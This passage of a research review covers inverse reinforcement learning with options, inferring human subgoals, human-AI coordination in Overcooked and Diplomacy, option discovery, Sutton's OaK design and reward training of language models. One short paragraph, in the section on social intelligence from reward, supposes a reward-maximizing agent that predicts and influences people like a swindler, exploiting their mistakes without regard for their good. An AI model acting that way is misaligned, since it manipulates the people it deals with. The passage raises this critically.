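Cundy and Filan correct the mistake by giving the person a set of multi-step options as well as the primitive actions. The person chooses among all of these by the Boltzmann rule. The observer sees each movement but not the option that produced it, so it has to add up all the possibilities:

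P(actions | R) = Σ P(actions | option sequence) × P(option sequence | R)

Suppose someone walks two steps east and arrives at a shop. At each point, they had a 0.3 chance of choosing a single step east and a 0.2 chance of choosing the option "go to the shop". They might have chosen two single steps (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), or one step and then the option (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06), or the option from the start (0.2). The total probability of the walk is 0.35. The observer repeats this calculation for each possible reward, because the chances of each choice depend on what the person wants.

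Cundy and Filan tested the method on a simulated taxi driver in a grid of 25 squares. The driver picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drops them at another. Each move carries a penalty of 1 and a successful trip earns 20, but entering up to five of the squares carries no penalty, perhaps because the driver enjoys those streets. The observer has to work out which squares these are. The driver's habits make this harder. For instance, they may take a route they know well to their workplace and then drive to the landmark next door. When the observer knew the driver's options, it kept assigning a high probability to the true reward as it saw more trips, while the standard method assigned it a probability closer and closer to zero.

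In a harder version, the observer didn't know the driver's options, only that there were at most three and that each led to one of 16 squares near the landmarks. After five trips, the observer gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, while the standard method gave it less than 0.03. The simulated driver chose exactly as the observer assumed, with the same β, so the result shows how much correct assumptions help. Real people may not fit those assumptions as well.

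Cundy and Filan tested their method on records of real people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The observer sees the first few clicks and has to tell the player's target from a random page that is equally far away, so guessing would be right half the time. The standard method was right 62 percent of the time on average. Adding options for reaching familiar pages, such as those on Europe and the United States, raised accuracy to 66 percent. The model that best fitted the data had about 150 such pages. An earlier program was more accurate, but it used features that researchers had designed by hand, largely from the text of the articles, while Cundy and Filan's model used only the links.

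The method is hard to extend to everyday life. Cundy and Filan's algorithm lists every sequence of options that could have produced a path. If any stretch of a path might be a single option, a path of 20 steps can be divided in 2¹⁹ (524,288) ways. A more efficient algorithm could add up these possibilities without listing them, because in this model each choice depends only on the current state, but an observer who doesn't know the options would still have to search for them. The taxi world has 500 states, counting the passenger's position and destination, and 6 actions. If each option assigns one action to each state, there are 6⁵⁰⁰ possible options, and the driver could have any set of them. Cundy and Filan made the search possible by restricting it to three options and 16 destinations. They say that their search method couldn't find the 150 options of a Wikispeedia player.

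They suggest that very good models of human behaviour could rule out most of these possibilities. Language models are an obvious candidate, because people constantly write about their plans, habits and mistakes. In 2024, researchers at MIT built an assistant called CLIPS, which infers a person's goal from their movements and instructions. It uses a language model to judge how likely a person with a given plan is to give a particular instruction. CLIPS did better than GPT-4V, a general model of text and images, used on its own, but GPT-4V is now several generations old.

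### Inferring the subgoals themselves

People are good at seeing subgoals in what others do. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) presents a model of how they do it. In the experiment, 29 adults watched workers cross a small warehouse to a delivery point and collect items on the way. Each job had one or more lists of required items. Workers could pick up extra items only if this added no steps to the route. For each job, participants saw eight paths and had to work out how many lists there were and what was on them.

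If a worker leaves the shortest route to fetch item 5, that is strong evidence that item 5 is on the list. An item on the shortest route might be there by coincidence, but this becomes unlikely if the same item appears in many paths. Nakahashi and colleagues' model makes both inferences, assuming that workers plan fairly efficiently between subgoals and that a few lists account for all the paths.

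The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.973 with people's answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. An otherwise identical version that interpreted each path separately had a correlation of 0.644. Most of the model's success therefore depended on the assumption that people return to the same few subgoals, which is prior knowledge about how people behave.

Nakahashi and colleagues then simulated a worker and a helper. The helper watched the worker set off, guessed what was on the worker's list and fetched one of the items. After seeing only a few earlier deliveries, a helper using their model did almost as well as one that already knew the lists. Because both the worker and the helper were computer programs, the experiment doesn't show whether people would find the helper useful.

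Nakahashi and colleagues' warehouse model and Cundy and Filan's model would explain some detours differently. If a taxi driver always passes their own workplace on the way to a landmark, the warehouse model would infer that the workplace is one of the driver's goals, while Cundy and Filan's model could infer that the driver only knows the way from there. An assistant that fetched things from the workplace would help if the workplace were a goal, but would waste time if the driver only went there to find the way.

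Subgoals that an observer infers can also speed up its own learning. In *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016), a program looks through several demonstrations of a task for points where the type of motion changes, such as the switch from pulling up to backing in during parallel parking. It treats these points as subgoals, infers a reward for each stage and tracks which stages are complete. With these rewards, a simulated car reached an 80 percent success rate at parking in 32 percent fewer steps than with a standard inferred reward. Learning was up to six times faster across the tasks tested.

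Engineers can also specify the stages of a task and have the program infer only the reward for each. Zhou and Li (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, used a task in which an agent has to find a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up an object. With a simple reward for each stage, in amounts chosen by hand, the agent learned nothing in 5 million steps. It helped to make the rewards depend on what the agent had already done, such as how often it had opened a door. The agent learned fastest when the program inferred the amounts of these rewards from a few expert demonstrations.

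### What behaviour alone can't settle

To find out what Maria wants, an observer has to assume something about how she plans. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that no amount of observation can remove the need for such an assumption.

They divide a person into two parts. The reward R represents what the person wants. The planner p is whatever turns wants into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. Together they have to produce the person's policy π:

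p(R) = π

The observer can see π, but neither p nor R. Any reward whatever will fit, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce π regardless. Maria's taxi rides, for instance, fit all of these explanations:

- She wants to save time but overlooks the bicycle.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants nothing at all, and takes taxis anyway.
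- She wants to waste time, but her planner turns her wants upside down, so she acts just like someone who wants to save time and overlooks the bicycle.

Watching Maria in other cities wouldn't help, because the observer can extend each explanation to cover whatever she does there. The problem remains even if the observer knows her policy perfectly, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. It also matters in practice, because if an assistant knows nothing about how rational Maria is, some reward that fits her behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss, whatever it does.

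When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. With a few more lines of code, a program that writes out any explanation of Maria's behaviour can also reproduce the behaviour, by running the planner on the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that only describes what she does. The explanation "she wants whatever she does" needs little more than that program, so it is about as short as an explanation can be.

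The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which of Maria's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Human biases are complicated. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The upside-down explanation is only slightly longer than the sensible one, since it adds little more than two minus signs. An assistant therefore can't rely on a preference for simplicity to decide whether to save Maria's time or waste it.

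This argument is partly mathematics and partly judgement. The claim that any reward fits any behaviour is a theorem with a one-line proof. Armstrong and Mindermann say it is a conjecture that every sensible explanation is long, because nobody has an exact definition of "sensible". The length of an explanation also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, though no ordinary language comes close to that.

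People infer each other's wants all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake. They want to find the smallest sufficient set and let the machine learn the rest. One early attempt starts with Boltzmann rationality and adjusts it to fit the systematic errors in a person's behaviour.

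Another reply is that the observer could ask Maria, who might say she forgot about the bicycle. But speech is behaviour too, and to interpret it the observer has to assume that people usually mean what they say, which is a modest and reasonable assumption to build in.

A third possibility is to look at how the brain reaches decisions. The theorem applies to an observer who sees only behaviour, and evidence from the brain might rule out a planner that ignores wants or reverses them. The observer would still need some way to decide which brain signals count as wants, so I think this reply narrows the result without overturning it.

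Some researchers would treat biases as a sensible use of a limited brain, adapted to our ancestors' world. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes people roughly pursue what evolution selects for, which they don't.

An agent that cares only about its own reward may never face this problem, because it only has to predict what Maria will do, and all four explanations predict that equally well.

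### Social intelligence from reward

Silver and colleagues define social intelligence as the ability to understand other agents and interact with them effectively. Their general argument applies here too, because an agent among people can usually collect more reward by anticipating and influencing what they do. A reward-maximizing agent may even do better than standard game-theory solutions, which often guard against the worst an opponent could do, because it can exploit the mistakes its opponents actually make.

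By this definition, a successful swindler is socially intelligent. The ability to predict and influence people is useful, but an agent that has it may not know what is good for them or try to bring it about. Experiments with cooperative games test only whether an agent that learns from reward, without people, can work with people afterwards.

Go makes this look easier than it is. In a two-player game like Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent can learn a strategy that does well against anyone, and an opponent's mistakes only help it. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistakes hurt both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) illustrates the difference with two tiny games. In the competitive one, the agent expects a reward of 3 but gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, it expects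 8 but gets 1, the worst possible result, because its partner makes a mistake.

### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, and both receive the same reward. Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or with a small population of other agents. Another agent learned by playing with a model of a person. The researchers trained this model to imitate recorded games between pairs of people, using half of the data from about 16 games for each of five kitchens.

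Agents that had trained only with other agents played very well together but much worse with a simulated person. The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one kind of agent. The agent that had trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In some cases, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people.

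The agents often failed because they followed one convention even when their partner followed another. In a ring-shaped kitchen, two cooks can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, and either works. Agents trained by self-play usually stuck to one direction and bumped into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, these agents used only one of the two pots, and stood waiting for soup from it while their human partner filled the other. People learned to work around such habits, which may be why the agents did less badly with real people than with the simulated person.

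Carroll and colleagues concluded that agents should learn about people during training. They acknowledged that the human model behaved more erratically than a trained agent, so it might have helped merely by exposing its partner to a wider variety of situations, but they thought this explanation unlikely.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that training with varied partners can help a great deal. They trained 32 agents separately in self-play, so that each could develop its own habits. They kept three copies of each, from the beginning, middle and end of training, to represent beginners, average players and experts. Then they trained a new agent to cooperate with all 96 copies, without showing it any human play.

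In a study with 114 people, teams with this agent served significantly more soup than teams with any other kind of agent, including one trained with a human model. People also preferred it as a partner. It used the two pots about equally, much as people do. The beginners and average players among its training partners mattered most. In tests with a simulated person, the agent and its partner served 10.6 soups per game on average, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained with experts alone.

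This is good evidence that an agent can learn to cooperate with people without having met any, but weaker evidence that human data is unnecessary, because the competing human model was crude. Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded games for each kitchen and used half of the data to train it. They also gave the agents some help, including a small extra reward for putting each tomato in the pot, and chose the mix of partners by hand. They warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large number of partners.

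They also say that their agent doesn't infer what people want. It needs a known, fixed reward, and it may be a poor partner if people approach the task with other preferences. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup, while the agent has learned that onion soup brings more reward. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method adds onions anyway, which produces a mixed soup worth nothing. The paper's remedy is to include training partners with a variety of preferences, even ones that bring less reward in the game, but someone first has to realize that people may have such preferences.

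Later work sought variety more deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains a set of partners whose conventions work badly with one another's, then trains an agent to cope with all of them. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people scored higher on average with this agent than with an expert human partner. The result is impressive, but it covers only one kitchen. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) combines the two approaches. It first learns to imitate a range of simulated partners, then adjusts the imitation to fit a small amount of human data.

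### Diplomacy with and without human play

Overcooked has few conventions, so a varied set of partners can cover most of them, but the board game Diplomacy has far more. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 to win. Everyone moves at once, and a unit can support another player's attack, so success depends on informal alliances. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

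*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called DORA that was trained entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA became better than any human. In the seven-player game, a single agent that had learned from human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA also did poorly against six agents that had learned from human games.

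DORA had therefore learned a way of playing that works well among copies of itself but badly among players with human habits. A lack of skill can't explain this, since agents with human habits did just as badly when outnumbered. More self-play wouldn't necessarily have helped, because DORA's strategy already suited the only players it had trained against.

The following year, the same group combined self-play with human data. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), each player in training maximizes

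expected reward − λ × (distance from human play)

The distance measures how much the player's choices differ from those of a network that imitates people, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, models other players as staying fairly close to human habits, but its own play can depart from them more freely. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one program and six people. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

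The penalty seems to have been important. Starting DORA's training from a policy that imitates people had improved its results against humanlike players, but DORA still drifted from human conventions during self-play. So in cooperative games, human data may have to remain part of the objective throughout training, whereas a program learning Go can safely stop using it.

Bakhtin and colleagues argue that self-play is not enough in cooperative games, even with unlimited computing power. Their clearest example is language, since agents that learned only from each other would almost certainly not learn English. Meta's program Cicero, which played the full game of Diplomacy in 2022, including conversation, learned from human games and messages. Across 40 online games, its average score was more than double that of the people it played against.

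General language models now start with English and a good deal of knowledge about alliances and betrayal. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), such models played the full game without special training, but they were too passive at first, and the researchers had to give them instructions about strategy. One small model, Mistral-Small, ordered its units to stay in place 58.9 percent of the time. Instructions to take more risks reduced this to 40.8 percent, and more forceful instructions reduced it further.

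### Whether people belong in the environment

A simpler game shows what DORA lacked. Two cars meet on a narrow road. Both drivers get a reward of 1 if they both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they crash. An agent that trains with copies of itself may settle on the left. It will then crash in a country where people drive on the right. Further training with its copies can't correct this, because keeping left already earns the full reward every time. An agent that trains without people can't learn from reward alone which of several equally good conventions people use.

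Defenders of "Reward is enough" can accept all of this and answer that Silver and colleagues count people as part of the environment and expect an agent's abilities to depend on the friends, teachers and libraries it encounters. An agent that shares the road with people loses reward whenever it keeps to the wrong side, so it has reason to learn the local rule. DORA had no people in its training environment, so it could not learn their conventions this way.

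This is a good defence of the hypothesis, since DORA's failure is weak evidence about what reward would produce in an agent that lived among people. It is less helpful to anyone who wants to build such an agent, because practising with people is slow. Strouse and colleagues trained their agent for a billion steps, and the people in their study played at 300 steps a minute. At that speed, one person would have to play without a break for more than six years to give the agent that much practice.

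## Whether agents can learn the structure and knowledge for themselves

Designers supplied the hallway options on the four-room grid, the list of objects in *Montezuma's Revenge* and the twelve rewarded items in Minecraft. Those who think reward is enough can reply that agents could learn such things for themselves. Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that a rich environment would require an agent to achieve subgoals even if no designer listed them.

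The strength of this reply depends on what the agent learns from. It might find subgoals through its own reward and experience, or inherit them from a search over many agents, as a gazelle inherits its fear of lions from evolution. It might also learn them from recordings of people or programs that can already do the task, in which case someone else discovered them. Klissarov and colleagues, who survey many methods of finding subgoals, add that it still isn't clear what makes a hierarchy good, so a designer can't simply tell the agent what to look for.

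### Options learned from the task's reward

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, described an agent that learns its options from the task's reward alone. The designer chooses the number of options. Each option starts with an arbitrary policy and stopping rule, and the agent learns what to do within each option, when to stop it and which to start next.

Inside an option, an action becomes more likely if it raises the return on the whole task. To learn when to stop, the agent considers the value of arriving in a state s′ while it is running option o:

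U(o, s′) = (1 − b)Q(s′, o) + bV(s′)

Here b is the probability that the option stops in s′. Q(s′, o) is the expected return from continuing the option, and V(s′) is the expected return from stopping and choosing again. A small increase in b changes U in proportion to V(s′) − Q(s′, o). The agent therefore raises b where choosing again is worth more than continuing, and lowers it where continuing is worth more.

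On the four-room grid, the learned options tended to stop near the doorways, where the hand-written options in the 1999 paper on options also stopped. The agent with options initially learned about as fast as agents without them, but it recovered faster when the researchers moved the goal after 1,000 episodes. An agent with eight options beat the original DQN on three of four Atari games.

The stopping rule, however, can make options too short. Suppose the agent always picks the best option when it chooses again. V(s′) is then the value of the best option, so carrying on never looks better than stopping. The rule therefore never makes an option longer, and it shortens any option that falls even slightly behind the best. If a robot is walking to the west door with an expected return of 0.895, and setting off for the east door would be worth 0.900, the robot becomes more likely to stop, though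 switching would gain it only 0.005. Errors in the estimates make this worse, because even the best option will sometimes look second best. Eventually every option may last a single step, which makes the agent a more complicated version of a flat one.

Bacon and colleagues noticed their options shrinking in the Atari games, so they added 0.01 to the value of continuing an option. With that margin, the robot would keep walking to the west door, but the designer chooses the margin. The 2017 paper *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* explains why something like it is necessary. Primitive actions are enough to solve any task of this kind, so options that learn only to increase the return "will tend to disappear".

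Options can also collapse in the opposite way, when one option learns the entire task and the others become unnecessary. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) trained an option-critic agent on another four-room grid. The agent reached the goal reliably but rarely learned four distinct, useful options, and some of its options looked random in most of the grid.

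Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, argued that options are useful because thinking is expensive. They charged the agent a cost η (eta) each time it switched options. If an option has a probability κ (kappa) of continuing at each step, its average cost per step is

(1 − γκ)η

With γ at 0.99, an option that always stops after one step incurs the full penalty η per step, while one that continues with probability 0.95 incurs about 6 percent of η. The penalty kept options long and improved results on Atari games. The designer still sets η, but its value needn't be arbitrary. An agent acting in real time loses reward whenever it spends too long deciding, as in Silver and colleagues' example of a lion attacking an animal that is still making up its mind. The Atari emulator pauses while the agent decides, so the researchers had to add the penalty themselves.

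Riemer, Liu and Tesauro (2018), in *Learning Abstract Options*, extended the method to options made of smaller options. A higher-level option can stop only when those beneath it have stopped, so it lasts at least as long as they do. Their agent needs no subgoals or extra rewards, but the designer has to decide how many levels of options it has.

### Subtasks that respect the reward

Sutton has taken a different approach, in which the agent sets itself extra tasks. For example, an agent might practise getting to a doorway and keep the resulting option for later. Earlier researchers usually had the agent practise taking the shortest route, ignoring the main task's reward. A baking robot that practised heating the oven this way might learn to do it quickly by burning whatever was inside.

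In a reward-respecting subtask, the agent collects the ordinary reward while it works towards the subgoal. It also takes into account how good a state it ends up in. Sutton and colleagues define the subgoal through a feature, which is a number that describes some aspect of the state, such as the temperature of the oven. The agent estimates the value of a state by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. If it stops in state s, the subtask credits it with

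V(s) + (w* − w)x(s)

Here x(s) is the size of the chosen feature, w is the feature's current weight, and w* is one of the highest weights it has had. For example, a hot oven is worth a lot on baking days and little on other days. The robot can practise heating the oven as if today were a baking day, so that it has the skill ready when it needs it.

Sutton and colleagues tested the idea on two rooms joined by a doorway. Reaching the goal in the second room gave a reward of 1. In the first room, a patch of squares, each with a penalty of 1, lay across the direct route to the doorway. An option that respected the reward went around the patch, while an option that took the shortest path went through it. Planning was much faster with the first option than with primitive actions alone. Adding the shortest-path option instead made planning slower, probably because the best plan hardly ever used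 it.

If the bonus is too large, the agent will cross the costly squares to reach the doorway sooner. In Sutton and colleagues' grid, going around the patch to the doorway was worth 0.895 when the bonus weight was 1. A short cut that saved six steps but crossed three of the costly squares would be worth about −2, so the agent would go around. With a weight of 100, the detour would be worth 89.5 and the short cut about 92, so the agent would take the short cut. They did find that a weight of 100 sent their agent straight through the patch. A weight of 10 still made planning faster, so the method doesn't depend on an exact choice.

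They also compared four kinds of option on a larger grid where one move in three went the wrong way. Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options and slowest with those from option-critic. Planning with primitive actions alone was slower at first but ended slightly ahead of planning with any of the options, although the difference was in the planner's own estimates and may not be significant.

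By wandering at random, the agents learned how to reach the doorways, how long it took, and how much reward they would gain or lose on the way. But the researchers had chosen the doorways as the goals to practise reaching. The method reduces the problem of finding good options to finding good features, which Sutton and colleagues describe as arguably the most novel and least proven idea in their work.

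### OaK, in which the agent poses its own problems

OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, is Sutton's design for an agent that also finds the features. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), an abstract from the Alberta research institute where Sutton works, sets out a loop of five steps. A baking robot might go through it like this:

1. It constructs a new feature from what it senses, such as a number that tracks how far the dough has risen.
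2. It sets itself the subtask of making that number high without giving up too much reward.
3. It learns an option that does this.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts how long the dough will take, what reward the robot will collect meanwhile and what state the kitchen will be in afterwards.
5. It plans with the model, and perhaps works out that it should start the dough before it heats the oven.

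All the steps run continuously and at the same time. The agent keeps track of which features and options have proved useful in planning, and drops the rest. It builds new features from the useful ones, so a robot that can make dough and heat an oven might then form a feature for having bread ready by breakfast. In principle, only computing power limits this process. The agent also learns a separate step size for each learned weight, which controls how much that weight changes after each experience. Sutton wants the agent to start with no knowledge of any particular world.

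Nobody has built a complete OaK agent. In a 2025 talk, Sutton marked some steps of the loop as done and others as waiting for better learning methods or a specific proposal. The main obstacle is that neural networks learn badly when they have to keep learning. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, new information overwrites old (catastrophic forgetting), and networks gradually lose their ability to learn anything new. An OaK robot that forgot how to knead while learning to use the oven would have no stable skills to plan with.

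The other large gap is in the first step, generating new features, which *Rich Sutton’s OaK Architecture Summary* (2025) lists among the work still to do. The robot can't set itself the task of raising dough until it has a feature that distinguishes risen dough from flat. OaK leaves the agent to find good features, which may be as hard as finding the good options that option-critic requires.

In July 2026, Sutton told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that OaK can't be implemented yet and that human-level AI may take 5, 10 or even 20 years (胡, 2026). Still, The Tech (2026) reported from a lecture in May that he considers large-scale pretraining and language models a "dead end" for superintelligence.

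Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed announced Oak Lab the same month as the conference. Both had been working at Keen Technologies, a company founded by the video-game programmer John Carmack, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. In the announcement, Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas, The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* reports. In their interview with Sequoia Capital, the founders set a target of a trillion-parameter network that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton said there that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" and pointed to his continual backprop method. These are goals and expectations, and Oak Lab, like Ineffable Intelligence, has attracted attention mainly for its founders' earlier work.

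### Structure from an outer search

Animals don't work out everything within one lifetime. A second process, evolution, has already adjusted what they find rewarding. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg treated this as a search over rewards. An outer process measures fitness, such as how much an animal eats in its life. For each candidate reward r, it lets an agent live and learn from r, and then checks the agent's fitness. The best reward is

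r* = argmax over r of E[ F(life of an agent that learns from r) ]

F, which the agent never observes, is the fitness of its whole life. E averages F over the environments the agent might be placed in, and argmax picks the r with the highest average.

In one experiment, an agent lived on a small grid with two boxes and gained fitness only by eating food from them. In one version, there was no food for the first half of its life, so an agent rewarded only for eating would have had nothing to learn from during that time. A search over possible rewards found that the best ones also rewarded the agent for opening boxes. Agents with those rewards spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which looks a lot like play, and were good at it by the time the food arrived.

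Opening a box is a subgoal, and the search found it without anyone suggesting a reward for opening boxes. But the researchers had chosen the features from which the search could build rewards, and these described whether each box was open. The search also needed a lifetime of experience to test each candidate reward. Similarly, a newborn gazelle learns to run from lions remarkably fast if we count only its own experience, but very slowly if we also count the lives of its ancestors.

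An outer search can also look for a better learning rule, which determines how an agent changes after each experience. People wrote the usual rules, including temporal difference learning. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) replaced most of the rule with a neural network. The network takes an agent's actions, predictions and rewards as input, and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. Some of the predictions have no meaning at the start, so training the network can determine what is useful for agents to predict. While many agents learned to play games, the researchers kept adjusting the network so that the agents would collect more reward.

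The rule found by searching on 57 Atari games beat the best hand-written rules on those games, including the one used by MuZero. It also did well on games left out of the search, and a rule found by searching over 103 environments generalized even better. So a learning rule can come from reward, even though it looks like something an engineer has to build in. The engineers still chose the games, wrote the network that produced the rule and kept an ordinary value function alongside the new predictions. The rule also contains knowledge about how to learn and doesn't give an agent subgoals for baking or Minecraft.

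### Subgoals inside a model of expert behaviour

A model trained only to predict experts' next actions may have to infer their goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model represents subgoals internally, and whether reinforcement learning can use them.

Their agent had to step on coloured squares in a set order. In one version it moved around a grid of 49 squares, and in the other it controlled the eight joints of a simulated four-legged robot. Stepping on a wrong colour ended the episode. The only reward was 1 for completing the whole sequence.

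Kobayashi and colleagues first trained a model on recordings of expert programs, without rewards or subgoal labels. The model learned to predict the expert's next action and, in most cases, next observation. On the grid, a subgoal was a particular pair of colours, and each recorded task had three subgoals in a row. The test had six, and the recordings never showed any two consecutive test subgoals in the order the test required, although they did show them in reverse order.

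The researchers then looked for subgoals in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. A simple classifier picked the expert's current subgoal from four possibilities about 30 percent of the time in the early layers and about 50 percent from the middle of the network onwards. The researchers could also steer the model by training one small adjustment to its activations for each subgoal. When they switched these adjustments on in the right order, the model completed the new, longer tasks at a high rate.

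The earlier adjustments relied on labels. To do without them, Kobayashi and colleagues froze the model and trained a second network, which they call a metacontroller, to steer it. At each moment, it either keeps its current adjustment or switches to a new one. During training, the metacontroller had access to later parts of the recording and was trained to help the frozen model predict the expert's actions. It learned to switch almost exactly when the expert moved on to a new subgoal, although nobody had marked those moments.

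Finally, Kobayashi and colleagues let an agent learn from reward by choosing adjustments instead of movements. Each adjustment lasts until the metacontroller's switch triggers the next one, so the agent makes only a few decisions per episode. They call this internal reinforcement learning.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which samples one movement at a time from the pretrained model, completed the test task about once in a million attempts. The researchers fine-tuned with GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. When every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. GRPO made no progress in a million episodes, and neither did an earlier hierarchical method. Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments. For the robot, the researchers measured success relative to the expert program,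 which completed only 70 percent of the test tasks.

A rough calculation explains the difference. If each adjustment reliably led to one of the four subgoals on the grid, an agent choosing at random would get all six right about once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts, which is rare but still frequent enough to learn from. In practice the adjustments were less reliable. When the researchers forced the robot's "go to blue" adjustment on partway through an episode, the robot reached blue 36 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent without it.

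When the metacontroller had to choose a new adjustment at every step, the agent succeeded fairly often early in training but then didn't improve. Lasting adjustments therefore helped with credit assignment as well as exploration. Nachum and colleagues, by contrast, had found that most of the benefit of hierarchy in their tasks came from exploration. When the researchers trained the two networks together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the beginning, which is another form of the collapse seen in option-critic. This didn't happen when the first network had already learned to predict and stayed fixed.

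The result is impressive, but the researchers urge caution because the tasks had subgoals by construction and the experts followed them. The robot's expert also learned with a signal indicating which way to go from every square, and got extra reward for moving that way. The recordings therefore reflected a designer's subgoals and reward shaping, and the model recovered some of that structure from them. It is an open question whether the same method would find useful subgoals in the much messier behaviour of people.

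### Reward training for language models

Language models are by far the largest example of agents that learn first from human behaviour and then from reward. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any worked examples. The model received rewards for correct final answers and for following the required format. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its answers grew longer, and it often checked and corrected its own work.

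The "Zero" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero recalls AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, much of it text that people wrote, including a great deal of mathematics. If a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens chose them at random, it would produce a particular ten-token sentence on average once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so there would be almost nothing to reward. DeepSeek's base model also had some of the reasoning habits before reward training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that it sometimes checked its own work.

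In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its old ones more reliably. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt, the reward-trained models did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems.

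For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5 percent of its attempts. After reward training, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its average on a single attempt has risen from 5 to 45 percent. But with 100 attempts, the base model has a 99.4 percent chance of solving each problem, while the trained model still solves only one. Yue and colleagues found this pattern of greater reliability and narrower range in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. By contrast, training on a stronger model's written reasoning did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

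Critics disputed what the test measures, because a base model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to get lucky. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions to hard problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used another model to check the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the steps and the answer were right. By this measure, the reward-trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent competition problems, however many attempts they had.

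The test also becomes meaningless if the number of attempts is large enough. A program that plays random legal moves will eventually play a perfect game of Go, but that doesn't mean AlphaGo Zero's skill was already present in its random starting policy. The pretrained model in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment could complete the test task once in a million attempts, so the agent learned something from a method that made it succeed regularly. A few hundred attempts is a fairer test, since a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts is plausibly using something it has already learned.

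Longer and more varied training gave different results. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model regularly succeeded on some tasks where the starting model had failed every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, training narrowed the range of problems it could solve, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The starting model had already trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, so the results are evidence that reward can extend a model's abilities, but not that it can replace learning from others.

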